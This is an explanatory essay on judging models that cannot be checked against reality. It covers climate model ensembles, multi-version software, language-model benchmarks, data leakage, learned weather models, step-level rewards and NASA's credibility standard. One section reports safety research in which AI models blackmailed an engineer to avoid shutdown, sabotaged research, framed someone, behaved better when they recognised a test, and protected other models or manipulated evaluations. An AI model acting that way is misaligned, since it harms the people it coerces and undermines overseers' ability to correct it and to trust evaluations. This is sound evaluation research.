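Lifland and colleagues estimated the date of the same event using different methods, and the results fell within about a year and a half of one another. Modellers in many fields rely on this kind of agreement when they can't compare a model with the truth. Developers of machine-learning systems rely more on benchmarks, which replace the task people care about with questions that somebody can already answer. Neither agreement nor a benchmark score directly measures whether a model is right about the question that matters.

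### How climate modellers compare their models

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) organises the largest comparison of climate models. In *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*, Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) expect more than 30 modelling centres to contribute to its seventh phase. Each centre builds its own model, and CMIP asks them all to run the same experiments, starting with a core set under simple, standard conditions. Other experiments simulate the climate from 1850 to 2021, change emissions of one gas at a time, or follow one of seven scenarios for future emissions.

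CMIP recommends that the centres use the same input data on greenhouse gases, sunlight and volcanic eruptions. If two models then disagree, the difference must come from the models themselves or from random variation in their simulated weather. CMIP now also requires every centre to document its model in a standard form.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses the results to map where the models agree. In its latest full assessment, it called a projected change at a given place robust if at least 80% of the models agreed on whether the quantity would rise or fall and at least 66% projected a change larger than natural variability. Parker (2024) points out in *Climate Science* that the IPCC doesn't claim such results are more likely to be true, although people often read them that way.

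### Twenty models that count as two

Agreement between models is good evidence only if they could easily have disagreed. Many climate models share code. Kuma and colleagues sorted 167 models from 38 centres into 14 families by shared ancestry (summarised in Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, 2024). The three largest families made up about 70% of the models in CMIP's sixth phase, up from 52% in the fifth. Two centres that use the same cloud scheme will tend to agree about clouds whether or not the scheme is right. Models that share no code still rely on the same physical theory and often the same input data, so a mistake in the record of past eruptions would affect every model that uses it.

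A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose n models have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two models have an average correlation of r. The variance of the error in the models' average is then (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance for one model. If the errors were independent, it would be 1/n times. The n models are therefore worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With 20 models and an r of 0.5, this is 20/10.5, or about 2. Adding more models hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. If r is only 0.1, 20 models count as about 7, and no number of models counts as more than 10.

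Shared errors also make the models look more accurate than they are. Suppose each model's projection of warming has a typical error of 0.5°C. The average of 20 models would have a typical error of 0.11°C if their errors were independent, but 0.36°C if the correlation between their errors (r) were 0.5. The shared part of the error moves all the models in the same direction, so it doesn't make them disagree. An evaluator who assumed independence and used the spread of the models to estimate the error of their average would get about 0.08°C, less than a quarter of the true figure.

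Nobody can measure r for the climate of 2100, so researchers estimate it from the models' errors in simulating the past. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, compared 24 models' simulations of the twentieth century. They found that the effective number was much smaller than 24 and that even models from different centres had similar errors. Parker says the effective number may be only about a dozen for recent collections of models. A dozen is still useful if the models' errors about the future are no more alike than their errors about the past.

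Some errors are common to most of the models. The western tropical Pacific has warmed strongly while the eastern part has cooled slightly, which is the opposite of what the models simulate on average. *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) reports that the observed trends there and in the Southern Ocean are at the edge of the range of the CMIP6 models or outside it. Hassler and colleagues, writing in Eos in August 2026, list other persistent errors, including Arctic sea ice that responds too weakly to global warming. Scientists found these errors by comparing the models with observations, and would have missed them if they had compared the models only with one another.

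### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Developers who work separately and share no code can still make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), asked students at two universities to work separately and write a program from the same specification. The program read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each student's version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of another program, which had already run on several million test cases.

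The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. They did so 1,255 times. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact mathematics but not with limited precision. Some programmers forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. All the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved students from both universities, so attending the same university did not explain them.

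The results are more encouraging for finding faults. At least one program failed on roughly 16,500 inputs, and on about 15,200 of those only one did. Comparing that program with any other would have revealed the failure. No more than eight programs failed on the same input, so a majority vote among all 27 would have been right every time. But few projects can afford 27 versions, and a vote among three gives the wrong answer whenever two of them make the same mistake.

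These programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson warned that other kinds of program might give different results. Hatton's comparison of nine seismic packages, which were much larger commercial programs, also exposed faults. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are experimenting with multiple versions again because language models have made programs so easy to write. Versions written by one language model may well share more faults than versions written by 27 students, but someone would have to repeat the experiment to find out.

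### When is agreement evidence?

Parker's *When Climate Models Agree*, first published in 2011, examined several arguments for trusting projections that climate models agree on and found that none of them worked for the models of the time. Her 2024 book describes a more promising approach that treats the models as voters on yes-or-no questions, such as whether summer rainfall will decrease in a given place.

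The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet proved that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. For example, if each of 11 voters is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 92% of the time. But if each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right 37% of the time.

The models need to be right more often than wrong on the kind of question being asked. A small shared bias can prevent this if the true change is close to zero. For example, if rainfall will rise by 1% but most of the models' predictions are 3 percentage points too low, most will wrongly predict a decrease.

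Parker proposes looking at how often models agree across many similar questions, as evidence of their reliability. Suppose 12 effectively independent models each make a yes-or-no prediction about rainfall at hundreds of places. At least 11 of them will agree at only about 2% of the places if each is right 60% of the time, but at about 88% if each is right 95% of the time. Frequent near-unanimity is therefore strong evidence that the models are not mediocre.

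Agreement between models isn't evidence against their being terrible, because models that are wrong 95% of the time would agree as often as models that are right 95% of the time. To rule that out, an evaluator needs other evidence, such as the physics in the models and their performance on past climates. Parker also assumes that the models are about equally reliable and that there are effectively at least six of them. Two models that were each right only 60% of the time would still agree at 52% of the places.

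According to Parker, the philosopher Corey Dethier thinks evaluators can usually assume that climate models are right more often than wrong on yes-or-no questions, because modellers build them partly from accepted physics and test them enough that they would probably notice a type of question on which the models did worse than chance. This argument is most convincing for questions similar to ones that observations can already answer. Dethier's *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling* adds that agreement between models is a reliable sign that a hypothesis is true only when the competing hypotheses are mutually exclusive.

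The IPCC usually makes a rough allowance for errors that models share. It fits a bell curve to the models' projections for a scenario and takes the range that covers the middle 90%, but says only that the real change is "likely" to fall in that range, meaning a probability of at least 66%. This seems better than taking the 90% literally, but Parker notes that one can ask why the IPCC lowers its confidence by one category rather than two.

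### Learning from disagreement

Models that give incompatible answers can't all be right, so disagreement can reveal an error even when nobody knows the right answer. O'Loughlin describes how climate scientists then look for the cause. They consider whether each result makes physical sense, draw on what they know about how particular components usually behave, and use statistical methods to reduce the output to a few main patterns.

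Diagnosing errors is harder with dozens of models than with one, because knowledge of how each model works is spread among many experts. Early comparison projects revealed errors that scientists could not explain, and Lenhard and Winsberg cited these as evidence that the models are too tangled to diagnose. O'Loughlin thinks the scientists may instead have failed because the comparisons were so complex. He suggests that modellers state in advance which errors they expect and compile a shared "error repertoire" to guide later diagnosis.

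Comparisons can also affect how much weight a model gets. The IPCC gave less weight to some CMIP6 models because they had simulated too much recent warming. The blog post *How to judge a model beauty contest?* accepts this as a temporary fix but warns that if one number decides whether a model is good, developers will tune their models to improve that number. A model with a poor treatment of clouds could then score better than a sounder one because its errors happen to cancel. The post suggests requiring acceptable results on several measures instead.

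### Do benchmarks measure what they claim to?

Machine-learning developers face the same incentives, because they constantly compare their systems on benchmarks. GSM8K, for example, is a set of primary-school maths word problems, and a language model gets a point for each exactly correct answer. People use the score to judge a broader ability, such as mathematical reasoning. A benchmark has construct validity to the extent that its scores are evidence about the ability people use it to judge.

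For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the papers defined the ability being measured, but 47.8% of these definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability. These percentages are approximate because reviewers assessing the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies had released without peer review.

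A benchmark can test less than people claim it does. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a maths exam that students take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score wouldn't show that a model can handle large numbers. A benchmark can also test skills it wasn't meant to measure. About a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed required answers in a particular format, so a model can give the right answer and still fail because the format is wrong.

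One way psychologists check what a test measures is to see whether its scores correlate more strongly with other tests of the same ability than with tests of different abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this approach to 56 AI benchmarks.

Small differences in scores may also be due to chance. If one model scores 80% on 200 questions and another scores 84%, the difference is about one standard error, assuming the two sets of results are independent. It would take nearly 750 questions for the same gap to reach two standard errors. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

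### Leaked questions and wrong answer keys

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, which may include the questions and answers in a benchmark. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of problem but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score 68%, because it gets all of the memorised fifth right and 60% of the rest. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, probably because the original questions had leaked. (Test data can leak into training within scientific studies too.)

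Scores can become inflated even if no model has seen the questions. Developers try many methods and keep those that raise the score, so their methods come to suit that particular test. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions secret and checking regularly for leaks. Developers can also generate new questions automatically, although this is easier for arithmetic than for medicine.

Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key hardly matter when models score around 40%, but they can decide the ranking when the best models score near the top of the scale and are a point or two apart. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 95%. A model that scores 99% must have repeated some of the mistakes, which suggests that its training data included the key.

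The scoring rule can cause similar errors. Most of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used exact matching for at least some answers, which could mark "one half" wrong if the answer key lists 0.5. They advise developers to check every question, especially in large or automatically generated sets. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 31.2% contained material written by language models.

### When models reach the maximum

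Once the best models can answer nearly all of a benchmark, it is saturated and no longer useful for comparing them. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard maths problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, which left almost the whole scale for showing progress.

Once the best model on such a test scores 98%, a much better model could score at most 2 points more. To compare models this good, evaluators need harder problems whose answers somebody knows or can check. As models overtake the people who write the questions, evaluators face the oracle problem again.

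### Training for the test

Developers can also raise a score by training on cases like those in the test. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) describes simulations that put AI models in charge of tasks at fictional organisations. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from doing this.

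Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations reduced its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% on three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit for a wider range of bad behaviour. They concluded that training on cases like the test had not reduced misbehaviour in the audit. They consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

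Training on a different dataset, in which users faced ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave advice, matched the best result on the original tests with about 1/28 as much data. The resulting model also did better on the audit.

Two models with the same score can behave differently elsewhere, so an evaluator needs to know how their developers trained them. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data. Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge that the audit covers only some of the ways a model could misbehave.

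A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In the 2025 simulations, Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. If a model can usually distinguish tests from actual use, even varied tests may make its behaviour look better than it is in actual use.

### What can a score support?

Benchmarks can still rank models and expose failures. A mistake in the answer key doesn't change the ranking if every model loses the same point. A leak can change the ranking if it helps only some of the models. The model above that scored 68% with the help of memorised answers can solve only 60% of such problems, but it would outrank a model that scored 65% without that help.

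Failures are often easier to interpret than passes. A model that blackmails someone in a simulation can behave this way in at least some circumstances, but a model that doesn't may still do so in circumstances that weren't tested. Anthropic has since run new simulations on models from six companies, looking for behaviour such as protecting another AI model or manipulating an evaluation. New scenarios can reveal problems that training has removed only in the old ones. Evaluators still need to check that a failure isn't due to something irrelevant, such as a confusing answer format.

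Showing that a model will work in a use nobody has tested takes more than a high benchmark score. Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise patients' records for the next doctor. A high score on medical exam questions shows that the model knows a lot of medicine, but not that it will notice a dangerous allergy mentioned once in a 200-page record, because exam questions usually contain the facts that matter and little else.

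The hospital would learn more by having doctors check each of the model's summaries of a random sample of the hospital's own past records that the developers had never seen. If the doctors found no serious omissions in 300 summaries, the hospital could be 95% confident that the rate of serious omissions was below about 1%. This would apply only to the same version of the model and to similar records, so a children's ward might need its own test.

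When nobody can check a model's answers in its intended use, a benchmark has to use other questions, usually easier ones. The evaluator then needs a reason to expect success on the benchmark to carry over to the intended use. One such reason is accuracy that doesn't fall as the questions get harder. A model that scores 98% at every level of difficulty is more likely to do well on slightly harder questions than one that scores 100% on the easiest nine-tenths and 80% on the rest, although both average 98%.

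It also helps if a benchmark's earlier scores predicted how well models did in real uses that people could check. Researchers often haven't looked for this connection. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 31.2% of papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

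## Can a machine-learning model be judged by how it was built?

When test scores don't show whether a model will work in a new use, an evaluator could look for evidence in how its developers built it. For a hand-written simulation, much of that evidence is in the code. For a machine-learning model, people write only the training program, which repeatedly adjusts the model's numbers to reduce its error on a set of examples. Reviewers can check that the program measures the error correctly and adjusts the numbers in the right direction. But they can learn little from the code about what the finished model will do, because much the same program can produce a model that recognises tumours or one that recognises cats, depending on the training images.

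Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite models that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's images but did not generalise to another's, because the hospitals produced their images in subtly different ways. This could have happened even if the training code had no errors.

Researchers can also examine the finished model. Some methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output, and one such analysis found that a climate network relied heavily on data from the North Atlantic, the Southern Ocean and Southeast Asia. O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, in *Moving beyond post-hoc XAI*, note that this shows which inputs matter but not how the network uses them. Different methods can also give incompatible explanations of the same output, a problem that 84% of the practitioners interviewed for one study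 had experienced. O'Loughlin and colleagues prefer networks with parts that people can understand. Beucler and co-workers, for example, designed the layers of one network so that its outputs had to conserve energy. A reviewer can confirm this property from the design, whatever parameter values training produces, but most of a network's behavior has no such guarantee.

### Why developers rely on held-out tests

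Developers mostly judge a model by its error on a held-out test set, because this works without any understanding of the model's insides. Suppose they draw n test cases at random from the cases that the model will meet in use, and the model was finished before anyone looked at them. Hoeffding's inequality then limits how far the error rate in the test is likely to be from the true one:

P(|test error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

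Setting the right side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln 40 / 2n).

With 10,000 test cases, ε is about 0.014. If the model gets 500 of them wrong, the developers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is within 1.4 percentage points of 5%. With only 100 cases, the margin is nearly 14 points. The inequality gives wide margins because it holds for any error rate. For an error rate near 5%, the usual approximation gives a margin of about 0.4 points with 10,000 cases.

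The formula does not depend on how many learned values the model contains, who wrote the training program or whether anybody reviewed it. A model with a trillion learned values gets the same margin as one with ten. This is why machine learning has been able to make measurable progress even though nobody can read its models line by line.

However, the formula depends on the two conditions, and a score alone doesn't show whether they hold. If some of the test answers leaked into the training data, adding more test cases of the same kind only makes the wrong score more precise. To check the conditions, somebody has to examine the development process, including where the test cases came from, when the developers separated them from the training data, and how often the developers looked at the results.

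### Data leakage

Data leakage is any flaw in how researchers collect, prepare or divide their data that gives a model clues it won't have in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews, covering 17 scientific fields, that had identified errors in a total of 294 papers. All 22 reviews had found leakage. By May 2024, the list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. These numbers don't show how common leakage is, because the list contains only reviews that found problems. The count of affected papers is probably too low, since most of the reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

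Leakage can happen in several ways:

- **The researchers don't keep the test data separate.** In a review of 100 neuropsychiatry studies that claimed to predict patients' outcomes, 45 reported only how well the model fitted the data used to build it.
- **The model uses information that it shouldn't have.** One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for high blood pressure.
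- **The test cases differ from the cases that the claim is about.** A study of tissue images had the same patients in its training and test sets, although the aim was to predict mutations in new patients.

Kapoor and Narayanan then examined the prediction of civil wars, where researchers believed that complex machine-learning models were far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. They found 12 papers that had used separate test data and published all their code and data. They found errors in exactly the four papers that claimed the complex models were better. All four had appeared in leading political science journals.

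The usual score in this field is the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where war broke out than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. After correction, the complex model's lead over logistic regression fell from 0.14 to 0.01 in one paper and disappeared in the other three.

One of the four teams had filled in missing values in the training and test data together. If a country's income is missing for a year in the test set, a program may estimate it from other records that include what happened in the test years, so the estimate can contain information about the answer. Princeton University says nobody could have caught any of the four errors by reading the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan found them by going through the code and data. Their review of the process corrected test results that had looked excellent.

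Another weakness, besides leakage, was that nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. One model had an AUC of 0.85 on a test set with only 11 outbreaks of war, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95.

Some kinds of leakage matter much more than others. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran correct and leaky versions of the same analysis on 2,047 datasets. Using the test cases when rescaling the data, which textbooks warn against, changed the AUC by no more than 0.005. Trying several versions of a model and reporting the one with the best test score raised the AUC by 0.040 on average, mostly through luck. For example, if 20 models are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the best of them will typically score about 85% when all are tested on the same 200 cases.

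Roth's figures are averages over ordinary tables of data, and a leak that is usually harmless can still ruin a particular study. Using the test set to help fill in missing values, which Roth classes as a negligible error, invalidated one of the civil-war papers. Leakage also affects image datasets. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found it in all seven of the popular datasets it examined, with up to 10% of images affected.

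A test set can also be free of leaks but too easy. Roth cites Recht and colleagues, who built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure. Every model they tried was 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set than on the old one. Roth blames years of reusing the old set, but Recht and colleagues thought the new images were slightly harder. If they were right, a model's accuracy can differ between two test sets by far more than the margin in Hoeffding's inequality, even when the second was carefully built to match the first.

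### Does documentation help?

An evaluator can check for these problems only if the developers recorded what they did. Researchers have proposed standard forms for these records. A datasheet describes a dataset, and a model card describes a model's purpose and how well it works for different groups of people. Kapoor and Narayanan added a "model info sheet" with 21 questions about leakage. They found that the sheet would have revealed the errors in all four civil-war papers, although they already knew what those errors were.

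The REFORMS checklist (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) covers more of the process. Nineteen researchers from several disciplines agreed on its 32 items, which are for studies that use a machine-learning model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Researchers who use the checklist must state which population the claim is about, why the data represent it, which version of the code they ran, which cases they left out, and how they kept training and test data apart.

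Developers and researchers often leave such questions unanswered. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) looked at model cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Only 57.7% of the cards had a section on training data, and about 30% of those sections were empty. In a later sample of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90% described the model's design and how the developers had measured its performance. Many mentioned limitations, but few described them in depth.

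Published medical research has similar gaps. According to an appendix to *REFORMS*, a review of 152 clinical prediction studies found that 98% reported where their data came from, but only 29% reported how they had handled missing values, the step that went wrong in one of the civil-war papers. Eighty-six of the studies recommended using their model in clinical practice, but 74 of those had not tested it on data from elsewhere. *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer diagnosis* found that none of the studies it reviewed gave the information needed to detect later changes in the patient population.

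Requiring a checklist seems to improve reporting. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) cites a review of 943 biomedical articles in which mandatory checklists increased the inclusion of the main methodological information by 65%. But better reporting does not guarantee better work. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects that someone who fabricated their results could fill in the REFORMS checklist as easily as anyone else. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that nobody can verify the answers on their own info sheets without the code and data, which can be hard to get. Researchers had promised to share their data on request in 1,792 biomedical papers, but provided none for 93% of them.

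Outsiders usually have even less information about the most capable AI systems. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored large developers on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 index added questions and companies, so part of the fall may be due to those changes. Training data was among the subjects the companies disclosed least about, and without that information outsiders can't check whether a benchmark's questions leaked into it.

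Kapoor and colleagues say that when it is easy to find out whether a model's predictions come true, that feedback is a better test of whether the model works than a checklist is.

### Learned weather models and record heat

Weather forecasters can compare their forecasts with the actual weather every day, and learned models such as ECMWF's AIFS have been accepted because they did well in those comparisons. But average scores mostly reflect ordinary weather. A physics-based model applies the same equations to a record heatwave as to any other day, while a learned model has no example of one in its training data.

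*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) summarises the first global study of this question. In that study, Zhang and colleagues found that three learned models underestimated how often heat, cold and wind records would be broken, and by how much. ECMWF's physics-based model did better. Zhang and colleagues concluded that learned models are structurally limited in forecasting unprecedented weather.

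Another possible explanation is that developers trained those models to minimize squared error, and the best way to do that is to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 37°C or 43°C, and the record is 41°C. The forecast that minimizes expected squared error is 40°C, which is below the record even though the chance of breaking it is 50%. A model can therefore underestimate records even if it can extrapolate.

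Newer learned systems produce many forecasts to show the range of possibilities. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested two of them on the heat records of 2022, up to five days ahead. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based set, compared with 9–17% and 11–21% for the two learned systems. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to 9–16%, so most of the gap on this measure came from a correctable bias. But the learned systems still did better than the corrected forecasts on scores that also penalise false alarms.

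Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four learned systems with the same physics-based one on forecasts up to ten days ahead. As the margin above the old record increased, the learned systems' advantage grew for heat but shrank for wind. The researchers also returned to the older type of model and found that changing only the oracle, the dataset they treated as the truth, could reverse the ranking. The verdict therefore depends partly on the choice of oracle, even for weather.

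Both studies cover a single year, and the records of 2022 came from a climate only slightly different from the one in the training data. The forecasts also started from the observed weather a few days earlier. The results are good evidence that learned models can go somewhat beyond their training data, but a climate several degrees warmer would be much further from that data.

### Learned models of unseen climates

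Nobody can score a machine-learning model on the climate of 2100. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest available test. Six groups submitted eight models trained only on a reconstruction of the weather from 1979 to 2014. The groups gave each model the observed sea temperatures and had it simulate the atmosphere up to 2024, so the last ten years served as a held-out test. They also ran the models with all the seas 2°C or 4°C warmer. The predictions for these warmer seas diverged, and Henn and colleagues note that those runs have no definitive right answer.

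Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, examined how well the models reproduced the 0.96°C of warming observed over land from 1981 to 2014. Physics-based models mostly gave between 0.63°C and 1.06°C, while the machine-learning models ranged from 0.26°C to 1.24°C, excluding one that cooled. This was not a demanding test, because all of those years were available for training.

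Some models that matched the record seem to have done so for the wrong reason. ACE2-ERA5, a machine-learning model, takes carbon dioxide as an input and reproduces the warming over land. When Baxter and colleagues reran it with carbon dioxide held constant and the seas warming as observed, the warming over land disappeared. In a similar experiment, physics-based models kept about two-thirds of their land warming, because warmer seas heat the air that reaches the land. ACE2-ERA5 had apparently learned to use carbon dioxide as a shortcut. If so, its results could be badly wrong in a scenario where carbon dioxide and sea temperature no longer rise together.

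Henn and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. They did not allow carbon dioxide as an input because it rises steadily, so a model could use it as a clock and memorise when particular events happened. But a model without that input may attribute the effects of carbon dioxide to the seas. Most of the AIMIP models reproduced the real cooling of the lower stratosphere, although they had no input that would cause it. Another model, cBottle, reproduced a regular reversal of the stratospheric winds, but only during the years in its training data.

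Baxter and colleagues judged some of these results by comparing them with physics-based models, which overestimate the warming high above the tropics by a factor of almost two. Some learned models do better there. But a perfect model isn't needed to know that the land should warm if the seas do.

A learned model's design can sometimes help explain its results. NeuralGCM, which combines a learned component with a conventional solver for the motion of the air, had the response to warmer seas closest to that of the physics-based models. Another model, DLESyM, fills in values over land by interpolating sea temperatures, and it underestimated the warming there. A reviewer might have suspected this from the design, but would have needed a test to learn how large the error was.

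*No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) found that the differences between seasons are a useful stand-in for long-term climate change, so developers could also partly test a model by, for example, keeping summers out of its training data and testing it on them. They could also train a model first on simulations of warmer climates and then on observations. *Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections* (2026) reports that corrections for heavy rain learned this way still worked in a warmer climate. That warmer climate must have been simulated, so the result depends on the physics-based models that produced it.

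Training on simulated futures also brings back the leakage problem. *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (2026) warns that the training data for such models may already include the conditions meant to test them. To find out whether a test was new to the model, an evaluator has to ask which simulations the developers used for training.

### Rewarding the steps or the answer

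Developers of language models face a similar choice between process and output when they train a model to solve problems by writing out its reasoning. They can reward the model for a correct final answer, or they can score each step. For example, a model that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer, 1/4. Rewarding that answer would encourage the model to use the same invalid method again, while scoring each step would not.

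In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared rewarding a model for its final answer with rewarding it for each reasoning step, using primary-school maths problems. Both methods produced about the same share of right answers, and rewarding the answer needed less human labelling. But the reasoning behind the right answers contained fewer mistakes when people, or a model trained to imitate them, had judged the steps. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems and about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. They trained one model to score steps and another to score whole solutions, and used each to pick the best of many attempts. The step scorer's choices were right 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the whole-solution scorer.

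Most developers have nevertheless kept to rewarding answers, according to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026). This takes few resources when a program can check the answer, and *VeriGate* (2026) notes that it is hard to cheat if the checker is trustworthy. A step scorer is usually another learned model, so it can be biased, and the model in training may learn to write steps that score well without being good. However, *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that giving a whole attempt a single score based on its answer penalises correct steps in a failed attempt and reinforces wrong steps in a successful one. Some newer methods reward both answers and steps.

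The case for scoring a model's reasoning steps is strongest where nobody can check the answer, but in those subjects people often disagree about what counts as a correct step too. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so visible reasoning is also becoming a weaker guide to how a model reached its answer.

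### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, without relying on a learned scorer. It checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, and it rejects the whole proof if any step does not. The part of the checker that applies these rules is small enough for experts to examine closely.

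If the proof checker Lean accepts a proof, the way the proof was produced gives a reader no reason to doubt the theorem. This holds even if the proof came from an AI system whose developers kept no records, trained it on leaked data and rewarded it for the wrong things. Developers can also use Lean to reward a model during training, since Lean rejects flawed proofs.

People still have to check that the theorem matches what they meant to prove. Suppose somebody proves that a sorting program always returns a list in order. A program that always returns an empty list would also meet this condition, because an empty list counts as ordered. The theorem must also include the condition that the output contains the same items as the input. A wrong assumption can also make a proof misleading, as it did with binary search, where the proof didn't account for the largest number a computer could store.

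A formal proof could establish that a climate program never creates or destroys water for any input, apart from rounding errors, but not how much the world will warm by 2100, because logic alone cannot determine how clouds, ice and people will behave.

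## What do standards and regulators accept when outputs cannot be tested?

Space agencies, medical regulators and banks often have to decide whether to rely on a model before anyone can compare its main output with reality. Their rules rarely forbid relying on such a model, but most require more evidence when the decision depends heavily on it or when a wrong answer would do serious harm. The rules differ in how much of that evidence can come from the development process.

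### NASA's credibility scale

According to *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, by Babula, Bertch and colleagues, NASA began work on its standard in 2005 as one of many responses to the loss of the Space Shuttle Columbia. A piece of insulating foam had hit the shuttle's wing during launch, and engineers estimated the damage with a program calibrated on much smaller debris.

In its 2024 revision, NASA split model assessment in two. Developers assess the model when they release it, and users assess its results each time they apply it to a decision. Together the assessments cover 11 factors, each scored from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4.

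| Factor | Level 1 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **The model** | | |
| Source data | Some data traced informally | All data accurate enough and traced to the real system |
| Verification | Informal checks of some features | Reliable checks of the whole program, with all errors within the requirements |
| Validation | A sound conceptual model | All outputs agree with the real system over its full range of operation |
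| Technical review | Informal review by colleagues | Independent reviewers approve the work and reproduce the results |
| Management of development | An informal process | A controlled process that the team measures and improves |
| **The results** | | |
| Match with earlier uses | Right type of model, but a new or very different use | Nearly identical to earlier uses and within the validated range |
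| Input data | Some data traced informally | All data accurate enough and traced to the real system |
| Uncertainty | Sources described in words | Statistical analysis of how all known sources affect the outputs |
| Robustness | Sensitivities guessed from similar problems | Sensitivities measured for most inputs and many combinations |
| Technical review | Informal review by colleagues | Independent reviewers approve the work and reproduce the results |
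| Management of use | An informal process | A controlled process that the team measures and improves |

Six of these factors concern data records, reviews and management, so a team can score well on them without comparing any output with reality. A high validation score is harder to get, because level 2 requires agreement with measurements from a similar system, or with a more detailed simulation that has itself reached level 2. The groundwater model of a nuclear waste site might therefore score 4 for its data, verification, review and management, but only 1 for its validation. An average of 3.4 would hide the model's main weakness. NASA advises against combining scores, because the factors are largely independent.

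NASA encourages each programme to set a target for every factor, and developers then report where they fell short. Managers can still use a model with a low score, but they should know that nobody has checked it against the real system.

How strictly a team must follow the standard depends on the consequences of a wrong decision and how much the decision relies on the model. NASA calls a model's influence "controlling" if there are no data from the real system or a similar one, and no other model to consult. Many models with uncheckable outputs are in this position, so the standard applies to them more strictly. NASA considers a controlling model a clear candidate for the full standard even if the worst consequence is a minor injury. If there are ample flight data as well as the model, managers have discretion even when lives are at stake.

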